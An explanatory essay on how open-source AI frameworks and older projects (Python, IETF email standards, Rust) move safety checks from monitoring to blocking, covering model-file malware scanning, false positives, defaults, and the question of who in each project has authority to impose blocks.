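# How open-source AI frameworks move from monitoring to blocking: authority, evidence and disputes

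## Open-source AI frameworks and the difference between monitoring and blocking

An open-source AI framework is publicly available software for building, loading or running AI models and agents (programs in which a model carries out steps on a user's behalf). Other people may change and redistribute it. Examples include PyTorch, which programmers use to build and run neural networks; Transformers, a library for loading ready-made models; and InvokeAI, a program for generating images on one's own computer. Many frameworks contain safety checks, which may look for malicious code in a file before the framework loads it, or for harmful content in a picture before the user sees it. Some checks only report what they find (monitoring), while others stop the operation (blocking).

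A developer can sometimes change a check from reporting a problem to blocking it with a few lines of code. The change can stop a real attack, but it can also break the work of people who did nothing wrong. Deciding when a check may block, who can authorize it, and how to resolve disputes over that decision takes more than programming skill.

A framework can be open-source while the models it runs are not. Developers often publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, under a licence that restricts their use, and such a model is called open-weight. The nonprofit Partnership on AI developed *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* from a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub. The document describes the models OLMo and Pythia as more open than Meta's Llama 3 because their developers released more components and attached fewer restrictions.

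### Who is involved

A maintainer is someone authorized to accept changes into a project's official version. Anyone can propose a new check, but it reaches ordinary users only after a maintainer accepts it.

A downstream project is software that depends on another project, so changes to that other project affect it. InvokeAI is downstream of PyTorch because it opens some model files with PyTorch's torch.load function. If PyTorch's maintainers make that function stricter, some InvokeAI users, who may never have heard of PyTorch, will find that a model no longer loads.

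Users of the software can also harm third parties, who do not run it. Partnership on AI gives the example of intimate images made of a real person without their consent. The developer of the image model could screen the training data, the developer of an application could add detection, and a host (a platform that stores and distributes code or models, such as GitHub or Hugging Face) could refuse to carry models tailored to making such images. Having so many parties able to act makes it quite possible that none of them will.

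### One scanner at four levels

A downloaded model file may contain runnable code, because many model files use pickle, a Python format that can carry instructions that execute when the file is opened. Programmers have known about the danger for years, but the format is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face in the year to June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. PickleScan, an open-source scanner, can read a pickle file without executing it and list the Python functions the file would import. The effect on the user depends on what the surrounding software does with that list.

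Monitoring means recording or reporting an action without stopping it. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the platform scans every uploaded pickle file and displays the file's imports beside it. This does not help users who cannot interpret a list of Python functions, and they can still download the file.

Warning means telling the user that an action is risky, or that the software will later refuse it, while still allowing it. Hugging Face highlights imports that look suspicious and puts a notice on the page. Its example, *unsafe-model*, carries the notice "This model has 1 file scanned as unsafe". The file imports exec, a Python function that runs any text as code. People browsing can easily ignore the notice, but it worries publishers more. In the forum thread *About unsafe file on hugging face*, a user named Harsh12 asked whether they would lose their account over the label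 on a 485 MB file, and a reply said it was only a warning. In another thread, *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, a publisher felt "pretty sure" that the label on its models was a false positive (a harmless action or output that a check wrongly flags or blocks) and asked how to contest it. The person who replied did not know the procedure but guessed that it was to email Hugging Face.

Blocking with an override means refusing an action unless the user explicitly asks for it. The Stable Diffusion web UI, another image-generation program, checks model files by default, according to *Command Line Arguments and Settings*, the project's reference page. In *Disco Diffusion error*, one user posted the message that appeared when the check blocked a file. It warned that the file might be malicious and that the program "is not going to read it", and the next line named the command-line option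 that skips the check. That option disables the checking of all PyTorch models, so a user who restarts the program with it to load one trusted file also lets later files load unchecked.

Blocking without an override means refusing an action and giving the user no supported way to proceed. InvokeAI scans model files with PickleScan, and until version 6.3.0, in 2025, users had no way to make it ignore a detection. A user with a flagged file could look for the same model in another format or do without it. A check can also become less strict, as this one did when the maintainers added an opt-out. They added it because a file too damaged to scan may be harmless and still work. In InvokeAI's *Releases*, they told users that they could now "dangerously, unsafely" turn scanning off, and they included the word "unsafe" in the setting's name.

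A framework can block an operation without allowing an override and still give the user another way to proceed. Hugging Face's Transformers library will not call torch.load with a PyTorch version older than 2.6, because of a serious vulnerability in that function. Users can still run the model by upgrading PyTorch or using a file in safetensors, a format that holds only data, and the error message lists both options.

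The scanner's mistakes do more harm at each step from monitoring to blocking. Hugging Face had a valid result for 8,859 files in the sample. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 that were labelled "unsafe" and judged every one benign. Used as warnings, those labels gave some publishers an undeserved badge, but a program that refused "unsafe" files would have stopped 21 harmless models from loading. Another 2,998 files, about a third, were labelled "caution", and a program that accepted only "safe" files would have refused those too.

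These figures may understate how well the labels work on obscure uploads, because popular repositories are unlikely to contain malware. The same team's headline finding, that PickleScan wrongly flags a quarter of benign models, comes from 706 files sampled because Hugging Face had either flagged them or had no result for them, so that rate does not apply to ordinary files.

The attacks are also real. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the platform found five malicious models, in a format other than pickle, with 2,428 downloads between them. Despite the paper's title, a download does not necessarily mean that someone was harmed. Finding five in more than three million suggests how much harmless material a blocking check must correctly allow to be worth having.

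### Defaults, and checks that fail

A default is what software does when the user has chosen no setting, and it can determine whether a security check runs. InvokeAI's release notes for a much earlier version had announced a scanner for new models, so users had some reason to believe they were protected. Yet *CVE-2024-12029* (2025), by the security-training company OffSec, describes a critical flaw in InvokeAI versions 5.3.1 to 5.4.2 that let a malicious model file run code on the machine. The function that opened model files could scan them, but only if the calling code turned scanning on, so the scan was skipped without anyone having decided to skip it. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 5.4.3 by making scanning the default.

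The same repair also made InvokeAI fail closed, which means refusing an action when a check fails or cannot finish. Failing open means allowing the action. The old code stopped the import if the scanner reported an infection, but loaded the file if the scan ended in an error. The new code stops the import in both cases.

Hugging Face's scanner, by contrast, fails open, meaning that users can download a file even if it hasn't been scanned successfully. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that a file with no badge may be queued or being scanned, or its scan may have hit an error, and users cannot tell which.

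Qin and colleagues have evidence both for failing open, which loads a file when its scan gives no valid result, and for failing closed, which blocks it. They found 685 pickle files without a valid Hugging Face scan result, about 7% of the pickle files in their sample, and manual inspection found nothing malicious in any of them. Failing closed on those files would have annoyed many people and stopped no attack. They also ran three scanners on seven attack files that earlier researchers had built to exploit differences between how scanners and frameworks read a file. None of the scanners completed a scan of any of these files, so software that fails open would have loaded all seven.

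The second result seems more important for a security check, because an attacker can make a scan fail on purpose, while honest publishers only do so by accident. But failing closed helps only if the software detects the failure. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes how the security firm uploaded a malicious file to a test repository on Hugging Face and the platform's scanners did not detect it. Failing closed does not help in that case, because the software treats the check as successful.

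A default matters even when users can change it, because they first have to know that the setting exists, understand it, and think it worth changing. Maintainers expect that most users won't change it. InvokeAI's *YAML Config* discusses a setting unrelated to safety, the compression of data sent to the browser. It says that the lowest level is usually better when the program runs on the user's own machine, but that the default remains the highest "only so that upgrading does not silently change" anyone's installation. That caution makes sense only if a great many installations follow the default.

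A framework's defaults also affect its downstream users. PyTorch's maintainers announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that torch.load would by default refuse files that need anything beyond a list of approved functions. *PickleBall* (2025), a study of pickle files on Hugging Face, estimates that this default prevents 15% of the platform's pickle repositories from loading.

### What a project controls

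Someone who runs open-source software on their own computer can edit it. Before version 6.3.0, an InvokeAI user who disliked the scanner and could program was free to remove it and publish the result as a fork, a separately maintained copy of a project that may drop or add checks. GitHub counts about 25,500 forks of the Stable Diffusion web UI, although that figure includes every copy made there, maintained or not. So "blocking without an override" describes a project's official version, but not every copy in use.

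Partnership on AI points out that people reach a closed model through the provider's own systems, where the provider can monitor and restrict their use, while many open models run on fairly cheap hardware with nobody watching. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with their safeguards removed. These are altered models, not frameworks, but their original developers had no more control over the copies than a framework's maintainers would have.

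Blocking can still be useful in open code. Most people install the official version, and anyone who removes a check has to remove it again as new versions appear, or maintain a fork. A block therefore prevents many accidents but does little to stop someone determined to get around it. Whether that is enough depends on whom the check is meant for.

### Consent to an override

A scanner for malicious files protects the user. Users do not want to run malware, so their ability to remove the scanner is only a minor weakness. A user who overrides the scanner accepts a risk to themselves, and if the software has explained that risk properly, there is a strong case for letting them.

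A content filter on an image model may instead protect other people from the user. A person shown in a fake intimate image has not consented to it, and the user cannot consent for them. Letting users override the filter puts other people at risk, so it needs a justification other than the user's own consent. One is that the filter wrongly blocks harmless pictures. Another, often given, is that determined users will edit the code anyway. That is a reason not to expect too much of the filter, but it does not show that the project should provide an override.

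Partnership on AI makes a related distinction between reckless use, which comes from ignorance or carelessness, and deliberate misuse. It suggests that measures built into a product should address both, and that misuse may also call for public safety measures outside the product.

The two kinds of protection cannot always be clearly separated. InvokeAI can serve several people from one machine, and whoever turns off scanning in its configuration file turns it off for all of them. Anyone who could reach the program over a network could exploit the flaw that OffSec described, without a password. Even a malware scanner protects "the user" in the simple sense only when the same person owns the computer, picks the files and bears the loss.

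### Three older projects

Developers of AI frameworks often document decisions like these only briefly. InvokeAI began to fail closed and changed its scanning default in version 5.4.3, but the official release notes cover both in a single line, in a list that also includes canvas adjustments. The maintainers may well have debated the two changes elsewhere. Three older projects regularly debate such decisions in public and keep the records.

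Most code that uses AI frameworks is written in Python. Python's developers propose and decide significant changes in public documents called Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs), which usually explain which alternatives were rejected and why.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a largely volunteer body, writes many of the internet's technical standards and publishes them as "Requests for Comments" (RFCs). It decides by rough consensus, which means that participants have considered and answered the objections, even if not everyone agrees. It also has a written appeals procedure.

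Contributors to the Rust programming language also write documents called RFCs, but they use them to propose major changes rather than to set standards. The responsible team debates each RFC publicly and announces a final comment period before accepting or rejecting it.

All three set up their procedures without AI in mind, but each has had to start refusing things it used to tolerate, over the protests of people who relied on those things. Anyone can read who objected, what answer they got and who made the decision.

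## How monitoring tools acquire the power to block

A check can stop an action only if it runs before the action happens and the software waits for its result. A log entry written afterwards may help an investigation, but it can't prevent the action. Python's audit hooks, two IETF email standards and the Rust compiler's warnings all meet both conditions. In each, someone can turn monitoring into blocking by changing a line of code or a single word in a settings file. They differ in who can make that change and who is harmed when the block is a mistake.

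### Python's audit hooks

The operating system gives an administrator limited information about a Python program. It may show that the program has started listening on a network port, but not what happened inside the program to cause it. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed making such actions visible from within Python, mainly through audit hooks. These are functions that Python calls when a program is about to do something sensitive, such as open a file, connect to another computer or run a system command. Steve Dower, a Python core developer, first proposed the idea in *PEP 551* (2017), together with security advice for administrators, and later separated the two. Python has included audit hooks since version 3.8.

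Suppose a program calls os.system, which runs a command in the operating system's shell. Before running the command, Python raises an event with a name ("os.system") and details (here, the command), and passes both to every hook in turn, oldest first. A hook that returns normally lets the command run, whether or not it has written a log entry. If a hook raises an exception, Python's usual way of signalling an error, Python skips the remaining hooks and does not run the command. A hook can also end the whole process immediately.

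This hook logs the command and then refuses it:

```python
import sys

def hook(event, args):
    if event == "os.system":
        print("os.system called with", args[0], file=sys.stderr)
        raise RuntimeError("os.system is not allowed here")

sys.addaudithook(hook)
```

Without the line that begins with "raise", the hook only monitors. It needs no further permission to block, because every hook that receives one of these events can also stop the operation.

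Python now raises well over a hundred kinds of audit event. Its *Audit events table* lists pickle.find_class, which Python raises when a pickle file refers to a function or class by name. A hook therefore receives much the same information as PickleScan extracts, but it does so while the file is loading and can abort the load.

Python raises events whether or not anyone has added a hook, so Dower measured how much they slow programs when no hook is attached. The vast majority of programs in Python's standard benchmark suite ran between 1.05 times faster and 1.05 times slower with the new code, which looks more like noise than a slowdown. Dower did not report the speed with hooks attached, reasoning that anyone who adds a hook has chosen to give up some performance. That is reasonable for a company deciding about its own servers, but developers who add a hook for all of a framework's users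 would need to measure the slowdown themselves.

A program cannot remove or replace a hook once it is installed. PEP 578 gives no reason for this rule, but Dower's reasons for a related decision probably apply. Nick Coghlan, another core developer, had suggested putting the audit functions in their own module. Dower refused because malicious code could swap a small module for a fake one and silence every event, which Dower called "a little scary" in an email of August 2017. Malicious code could likewise start by removing a hook if hooks were removable. Because they are not, a hook that blocks by mistake keeps doing so until the program restarts, unless its author built in a way to turn it off.

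#### Why Dower preferred detection

Dower denied that a tool able to refuse all these operations is a sandbox, an environment that confines untrusted code so that it can do no harm. Developers' many attempts to build a sandbox inside Python had all failed, because ordinary programs need the same functions that a sandbox has to restrict. For instance, Python needs the ability to turn text into runnable code in order to import modules from their source files. If that ability remains in any form, untrusted code has too many indirect ways to reach it. Dower also knew of no feasible general way to decide whether an operation is safe.

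Dower also argued that, against an intruder, detection matters more than early prevention, because an attacker whose first method fails will generally switch to another that is harder to notice. PEP 551 ranks preventing malicious use as "valuable", detecting it as "important" and detecting attempts to bypass detection as "critical". It advises administrators not to abort most actions that could occur in normal use, and to log an event before aborting anything: "You will regret not knowing why your process disappeared." Dower and Heimes's conference slides, *Auditing hooks and security transparency for CPython* (2019), list the possible responses to an event as doing nothing, logging it, aborting it and aborting everything, and give "log it" as the correct answer.

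This argument is convincing when the attacker is the kind PEP 551 describes, who stays hidden in an organization's network and extracts data over time while staff collect and study the logs. It is much less convincing for someone generating images at home, because nobody reads that person's logs and a malicious model file could copy their passwords as soon as they open it. Dower acknowledges in PEP 551 that logging has no value unless someone reviews and analyzes the logs.

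#### Who decides what a hook refuses

Python has no hooks attached by default. PEP 551 recommends that administrators build their own version of the program that starts Python, attach a hook before any Python code runs, and choose which operations it should block. Its sample version, spython, blocks every call to os.system but allows subprocess.Popen, another way to run commands, because many legitimate programs use it. It also blocks most pickle files from importing functions or classes, which would stop many harmless files from loading on a general-purpose computer. Official releases of Python do not include spython. Dower told Coghlan that auditing the ordinary Python on a Linux system shouldn't break anything, but that aborting operations made sense only in a "fully (or mostly) controlled environment".

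Gregory P. Smith, who also works on Python, doubted that the hooks would be useful for long, since attackers could learn to disable them in memory first. Dower agreed that this was possible but said the attempt should trigger at least one very unusual event, whereas attackers could already alter Python undetectably. He added that the hooks were not "free security" and would benefit only administrators who invested in using them.

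Those administrators also have to work out what they are defending against. In *PEP 578*, a mailing-list thread about the proposal, Ivan Pozdeev (2019) asked Dower for a threat model, an account of which uses the hooks should protect and from what. He argued that without one it was pointless to discuss whether the hooks were an effective security measure, because nobody could know whether they covered everything. Dower (2019) replied that "Threat models have to be designed by the user", because Python's users were too diverse for its developers to predict. Christian Heimes, the developer appointed to rule on the proposal, accepted it that May.

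Dower's answer fits a feature that does nothing until someone turns it on. But Pozdeev had identified a gap, since someone who learns that hooks can abort operations may assume they are enough to contain hostile code. In 2021 the security contest AntCTF x D^3CTF included a challenge built on that assumption, and Python's security team received several reports of problems as a result. Victor Stinner, posting on Python's bug tracker as vstinner (2021), explained that the hooks could never be a complete sandbox because they rely on a list of things to deny, which an attacker can get around with a single operation the list leaves out.

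Dower (2021) replied forty minutes later and explained more clearly what people could expect. Hooks added after Python has started are for logging and debugging, so a way around them is not a security flaw. Nobody should be able to bypass hooks added before Python starts without first triggering an event that reveals the attempt, so a silent bypass of those hooks is a flaw to report. This was at least part of the threat model Pozdeev had asked for two years earlier.

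Heimes (2021) agreed that the documentation should explain the hooks' purpose, but Dower (2022), *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes*, added the warning only twenty months later. The reference page for Python's *sys* module now warns that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks added from Python, including the example above. PEP 551, which held most of the practical advice, is marked as withdrawn, with a note recommending that readers consult their own security experts.

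### Testing and enforcing encrypted email

Mail servers usually encrypt a message in transit if both support it. But an attacker between them can delete the receiving server's offer of encryption, and the sending server will then transmit the message unencrypted. *SMTP MTA Strict Transport Security (MTA-STS)* (Margolis, Risher and colleagues, 2018), an IETF standard, lets the owner of an internet domain ask senders to refuse to deliver mail in that situation.

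The domain owner publishes a policy that lists the domain's mail servers and sets a mode. A sending server that supports MTA-STS fetches the policy. Before delivering a message, it checks that the receiving server is on the list, offers encryption and has a valid certificate, which proves the server's identity. In "testing" mode, the sender may deliver the message even if the check fails, and it reports the failure to the domain owner if both sides support a companion reporting standard. In "enforce" mode, it must not deliver the message to a server that fails the check.

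Because the check is the same in testing and enforce modes, a domain owner can see from the reports which deliveries enforcement would have stopped. In an example from Margolis and colleagues, the owner starts in testing mode to confirm that the server list is correct and the servers' certificates are valid. After correcting any mistakes, the owner can replace "testing" with "enforce" and change the policy's identifier so that senders fetch the new version.

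Clean reports do not prove that enforcement is safe. Some senders never send reports. Senders also normally try a domain's main mail server first and may not contact the backup until the main one fails, so an invalid certificate on the backup can go unnoticed throughout the test. Under enforcement, the owner would discover the mistake just when the backup was needed.

The standard does make it fairly easy to recover from such a mistake. If the policy prevents delivery, the sender should treat the failure as temporary and try again later, and it must check for a newer policy before giving up permanently. To abandon MTA-STS, an owner publishes a policy with a third mode, "none", and a short lifetime such as one day, then waits for senders' stored copies of older policies to expire.

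Those stored copies can last up to about a year. Margolis and colleagues wanted long lifetimes because an attacker who interferes with the lookup can make a domain appear to have no policy, but a sender with a stored copy keeps applying it. A sender that has no copy and cannot fetch one, as can happen on first contact, must deliver the message as if the domain did not use MTA-STS.

### DMARC and the mailing lists

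While MTA-STS covers mail going to a domain, DMARC, another email standard, covers mail that claims to come from one and is meant to catch forged sender addresses. A message passes the receiving server's check if it came from a server authorized by the domain in the "From" line or if it carries that domain's valid digital signature.

The domain owner publishes a policy for messages that fail. With "none", the owner requests no special treatment. With "quarantine", the owner asks receivers to treat the message as suspicious, which usually means putting it in the spam folder, where the recipient can still find it. With "reject", the owner asks them to refuse it. The current version of the IETF standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, published in May 2026, calls all of these only a "message handling preference", which the receiver may weigh along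 with other information.

Domain owners can ask receivers for regular summaries that count the messages from each sending server and show whether they passed. Brotman (2026) sets out the format in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) Aggregate Reporting*. A company that starts with a policy of "none" may discover that a firm it hired to send newsletters is failing the check, and can authorize that firm's servers before asking receivers to block messages that fail.

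The 2026 standard also lets an owner mark a policy as a test. According to *DMARC is now a Proposed IETF Standard*, by the email-security company Mimecast, receivers should then apply the policy one step less strictly, treating "quarantine" as "none" and "reject" as "quarantine". The option replaced a setting that applied a policy to only a percentage of messages, which receivers had implemented inconsistently. A DMARC owner who tests "reject" is still asking receivers to send failing messages to spam, whereas testing in MTA-STS never stops a message.

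#### Yahoo's change in 2014

In April 2014 Yahoo changed the policy for yahoo.com to "reject". Spammers were sending large amounts of mail with forged Yahoo addresses, often to people in the supposed sender's address book, and the new policy let other providers refuse it. It also caused them to refuse genuine messages that Yahoo's users had sent to mailing lists.

When a Yahoo user posts to a mailing list, the list's own server, which Yahoo has not authorized, sends a copy to all the other members. Many lists also add a footer or put the list's name in the subject line, and either change can invalidate Yahoo's signature. The copy then fails both of DMARC's checks, even though a real Yahoo user wrote the message and the list did what its members wanted.

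Large providers that honoured the policy, including Gmail, returned these copies to the lists as undeliverable. Mailing-list software commonly treats repeated returns as a sign that an address no longer works, so some lists suspended the subscribers whose providers had returned the mail. A Gmail user could lose a subscription because someone else on the list had posted from Yahoo. John Levine, who later co-edited the 2026 standard, complained on the IETF's discussion list that Yahoo had broken every mailing list in the world, including the IETF's. AOL adopted "reject" later the same month.

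Many lists responded by replacing the author's address in the "From" line with the list's own. The messages then passed, but readers could no longer see the author's address or reply to it as easily. Volunteers also had to change software that had worked for years, because of a Yahoo policy that neither they nor their subscribers had chosen.

Better monitoring might not have prevented this. A DMARC summary can show that an unfamiliar server sent two hundred messages from yahoo.com addresses and that all of them failed, but not whether the server belongs to a spammer or a gardening club. Even a domain owner who works out which it is cannot repair the club's mailing list, and may decide that stopping the forgeries is worth the damage. Much of that damage falls on people who never see the summaries, which go to the domain owner.

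Receivers could have limited the harm by recognizing mailing lists and accepting their mail anyway. The 2026 standard, as quoted by Proofpoint, another email-security company, advises receivers not to reject messages "solely because of a published policy of 'reject'". IETF participants argued for years over whether the standard should also discourage domains like Yahoo's from publishing "reject".

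### Rust's lint levels

The Rust compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. It also runs many lints, which are checks for code that is legal but probably mistaken or unwise. Each lint has a level. At "allow" the compiler doesn't report the problem, at "warn" it prints a message and continues, and at "deny" it reports an error and doesn't build the program.

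The compiler's developers choose each lint's default level. An unused variable produces a warning because it is untidy but often harmless. A lint set to "deny" blocks code that tries to store the number 1,000 in a variable that can hold only 0 to 255, because hardly anyone would do that on purpose. Programmers can raise or lower these levels for a whole project or for a few lines, so they can override the block.

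A stricter level, "forbid", also stops the build, but code further down cannot relax it. Programmers often apply it to unsafe code, Rust's term for code in which the compiler cannot guarantee that the program uses memory correctly. With one line at the top of a project, a reviewer can then be sure that nobody has added an exception elsewhere. Anyone who can edit that line can still delete it, but a reviewer can easily spot the deletion.

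These levels could have caused Rust a problem like Yahoo's. Suppose a library's author sets all warnings to "deny", and the compiler's developers later add a new warning that applies to the library. The library no longer builds, and neither does any program that depends on it. The author's strict setting thus breaks builds for downstream programmers, who may not be able to change the library. Something similar happened in 2015, when the compiler's developers extended a lint for missing documentation to cover constants. Some projects that had set the lint to "deny" stopped building, although their code was no worse than before.

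Rust's developers responded with a cap on lints. When Cargo, Rust's standard build tool, compiles a library downloaded from elsewhere, it has the compiler treat every lint as no stricter than "allow", even if the library sets it to "forbid". Authors can be as strict as they like while working on their own code without stopping anyone else from building it.

The cap applies only to lints, so a library that breaks the rules of the language still fails to build. It also hides ordinary warnings about downloaded libraries from the people who use them, and some of those warnings may point to real bugs. As part of Rust's procedure for turning warnings into errors, Cargo can still report certain problems that a future compiler will reject, even in a dependency.

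### Who throws the switch

The organization that runs the software decides what Python's hooks block. It also reads the logs and deals with the consequences if a hook stops something useful. Python's maintainers could add the power to block without deciding what anyone should block, and no existing program stopped working because of it. However, people who never set up a hook get no protection.

Under email policies, a domain owner asks for a block and other people's servers carry it out. This works reasonably well for MTA-STS because an owner who makes a mistake loses incoming mail and so has a strong reason to correct it, although senders are inconvenienced too. DMARC gives the owner less reason to be careful. For example, Yahoo gained protection from forgery, but much of the resulting disruption fell on mailing-list operators.

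In Rust, the compiler's developers set the default for whether a lint warns or blocks, and programmers can change it for their own code. The cap on lint levels keeps one programmer's choice from breaking another's build. DMARC's only comparable safeguard is that receivers may ignore a domain's policy, and mailing-list operators could not count on them to do so in 2014.

AI frameworks can use any of these arrangements. A company could attach a Python hook that stops suspicious pickle files on its own servers without anyone outside noticing. PyTorch's stricter default for torch.load has a much wider effect, because PyTorch has no cap like Cargo's to protect downstream projects.

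## Who has authority to make blocking the default

When PyTorch's maintainers made torch.load stricter, they decided for everyone who installs PyTorch. A project needs a rule about who may make such decisions and a way to remove people who make them badly. Many projects start with neither, and the founder decides. Programmers jokingly call this founder a "benevolent dictator for life", or BDFL. PyTorch and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools, later included the term in their formal rules.

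### Python after van Rossum

Guido van Rossum created Python and was its "benevolent dictator for life" (BDFL) until 2018. Someone who wanted a significant change would try the idea out on one mailing list, write a Python Enhancement Proposal (PEP), and then defend it on a second list, where Python's core developers debated it. Van Rossum then accepted or rejected it. The Register's *Python creator Guido van Rossum sys.exit()s as language overlord* (2018) describes him as signing off on every PEP personally, but Edge (2018), in *Python post-Guido*, reports that he sometimes let another developer, the "BDFL-Delegate", decide. Heimes later ruled on Dower's audit hooks in that role.

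PEP 572 tested this authority. *Guido van Rossum Steps Down as Python BDFL* (2018) describes it as a proposal for a new operator, ":=", that lets programmers name a value in the middle of an expression. The operator blocked nothing, and programmers who disliked it could leave it out of their code. Yet Edge thought the discussion was probably the worst in Python's history. It filled several enormous threads on two mailing lists, and people kept repeating arguments that the PEP's authors had already answered. Two polls went against the proposal. Van Rossum had become a co-author towards the end, so he was ruling on a text he had helped to write.

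Van Rossum accepted the proposal and then resigned as Python's BDFL in July 2018. *Transfer of power* (Coghlan, 2018) quotes his message that he never again wanted "to fight so hard for a PEP" and find that so many people despised his decisions. Nobody had disputed his right to decide, and the operator became part of Python, but deciding against so much opposition made him unwilling to keep that authority.

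Van Rossum named no successor and left the core developers to decide how Python would be governed. Victor Stinner suggested that they vote on each feature, as PHP's developers do. Brett Cannon objected that shifting majorities would make Python's design inconsistent. Many preferred a small governing group, perhaps of three people, but Łukasz Langa pointed out that a company could take over a group of three by employing two of its members.

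The core developers chose among several written proposals that December. Of the 94 eligible developers, 62 voted, and PEP 8016 beat each rival in a head-to-head comparison (Python, 2018). It created a five-member Steering Council. Python's *PEP 8016* lists "Be boring" as its first goal because its authors did not consider themselves experts in governance. They borrowed heavily from Django, a web framework written in Python.

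Under Python's current rules, set out in *PEP 13* (2018), the core team, the volunteers who manage Python, elects a new council after each feature release. The council can accept or reject any PEP by a majority of the members who do not abstain, and members with a conflict of interest must abstain. It can also delegate rulings, and should use its own powers as rarely as possible. In PyCoder's Weekly's *An update on Python's governance*, Cannon described the council as having "absolute power" over everything except its own election.

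The core team can take that power back. If one member calls for a vote of no confidence and another seconds it within a week, two-thirds of those voting can remove one council member or all five. Changing PEP 13 also takes two-thirds of the core team's votes, so the council alone cannot extend its term or loosen its limits. The council can expel a core team member if at least two-thirds of the council agrees (four of five when everyone votes), but not during a no-confidence vote.

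If someone proposed that ordinary Python should refuse suspicious pickle files, Python's steering council or its delegate would decide, and the core team could punish a bad decision. The millions of people who only use Python would have no vote, and neither would companies that run it on all their servers, though any of them could argue their case and perhaps persuade a core developer.

### The IETF's limited power

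No single person at the IETF has van Rossum's old role. Volunteers write standards together in working groups, and each group's chairs judge whether it has reached rough consensus. The Internet Engineering Steering Group then decides whether to approve the document. The steering group's members, the area directors, also appoint the working-group chairs and can replace them.

The IETF chooses most area directors through a committee of ten people, drawn at random from volunteers who have taken enough part in its work. The Internet Architecture Board, another IETF body, must confirm the committee's choices. A company could improve its chances of being represented on the committee by encouraging many employees to volunteer, but no more than two members can have the same employer. Participants can also petition to recall a director, and a separate committee then decides by a three-quarters vote.

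All this authority applies only to documents. The steering group can approve a standard that requires mail servers to refuse certain messages, but it cannot make anyone follow it. It also cannot stop companies from acting before a standard exists. When Yahoo switched to "reject" in 2014, the IETF had not yet published any RFC on DMARC. Neither Yahoo nor the providers that honoured its policy needed a working group's permission, and the mailing-list operators could not turn to any IETF office with the power to overrule those companies.

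### Rust's teams and the moderators' resignation

Rust divides authority by subject. RFC 1068, which *core (governance)* reproduces, added specialist teams to the original core team and moved most RFC reviews to those teams. The language team, for instance, rules on changes to the language and normally decides whether the compiler should reject code it used to accept with a warning. Levick and Bos (2021), in *Follow-up on the moderation issue*, explained that the core team did not make decisions within another team's area.

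This arrangement spread the technical work among people who understood it, but it did not provide for complaints about the core team. In November 2021 the whole moderation team, which enforced Rust's code of conduct, resigned. Slashdot's *Rust's Moderation Team Resigns to Protest 'Unaccountable' Core Team* quotes moderator Andrew Gallant's resignation letter, in which he accused the core team of "placing themselves unaccountable to anyone but themselves".

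Levick and Bos gave the leadership's account the following month. The two teams had disagreed over a moderation case in which the core team had a stake. They usually reviewed cases about Rust team members together, but here the core team would have been judging its own case, and the project had no other procedure. The disagreement lasted eight months, and by the end neither team trusted the other.

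The leadership kept the details of the case private to protect the people involved, including those who had reported it, so outsiders cannot judge who was right. Gallant blamed the core team for escaping scrutiny, while Levick and Bos, writing for a group that included the core team, blamed a missing process. By both accounts, the moderators had nobody to turn to when the core team disagreed with them, and the only way they had left to apply pressure was to leave.

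Repairing this took a year and a half. Two new moderators, Josh Gould and Khionu Sybiern, took over the case. In *Concluding the events of last November*, Sybiern (2022) announced in May that they had resolved it and attributed the delay partly to poorly defined procedures. Meanwhile, an interim group called "leadership chat" ran the project. According to the Rust Project's *Governance Update* (2022), it consisted of the core team, the moderators, the leads of the other teams and Rust's representatives on the board of the Rust Foundation, which supports the project.

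In 2023, the interim group itself mishandled its dealings with an invited conference speaker. The news site DevClass quoted an official apology that blamed the group's "decision-making and communication processes". Although all the leaders were now in one conversation, it was still unclear when the group had decided something or who could speak for it.

The Rust Project's *Introducing the Rust Leadership Council* (June 2023) announced that RFC 3392 had replaced the core team and leadership chat with a permanent council, made up of one representative from each top-level team. There were nine such teams then, and there are seven now.

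The new council has less control over technical questions than Python's. Under the rules in the Rust Project's *Leadership Council*, it deals mainly with work that no team owns and "should almost never" go against a team's wishes. It normally decides by consent, which means that all but two representatives must review and agree to a proposal and none may have an unresolved objection. With seven members, five must agree and any one can block. In Python, three votes out of five are enough. Rust's rule makes it hard to push a decision past a dissatisfied team. It also means the council sometimes makes no decision, because the rules deliberately include no compulsory way to break a deadlock.

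If any team other than the moderation team deliberately acts in bad faith towards the rest of the Rust Project, the project's council can move the team's responsibilities elsewhere or abolish the team. Under the project's *Moderation, disagreements, and conflicts*, the council cannot overturn a moderation decision, but it can order an audit by reserve moderators who belong to neither body. The moderators can remove a representative from the council, but doing so automatically triggers an audit of the moderators' conduct.

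As a last resort, the council or the moderation team can dissolve both bodies by a unanimous vote. The teams then send new representatives, and the reserve moderators take over. Members who lose their seats this way may not serve on either body for at least a year. This rule lets the moderators remove the leadership, which they could not do in 2021, when they could remove only themselves.

The council also has no administrative passwords. Rust's infrastructure team controls access to the project's systems, so the council would have to persuade that team to make any change the team considered illegitimate.

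### PyTorch's maintainers and its foundation

PyTorch's governance page for version 2.1 describes a more traditional hierarchy. Module maintainers approve changes to their own part of the software. Core maintainers oversee the whole project and can veto any module maintainer's decision. When the core maintainers cannot agree, the lead core maintainer decides. The core maintainers and the lead are expected to explain their decisions publicly.

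Under PyTorch's governance rules, an ordinary change needs only one maintainer's approval. A change that breaks existing programs, such as the stricter default for torch.load, also requires a public discussion on GitHub beforehand. Developers of downstream projects such as InvokeAI could object there and warn that their users' models would stop loading. The maintainers make the final decision, and the rules give downstream projects no vote or veto.

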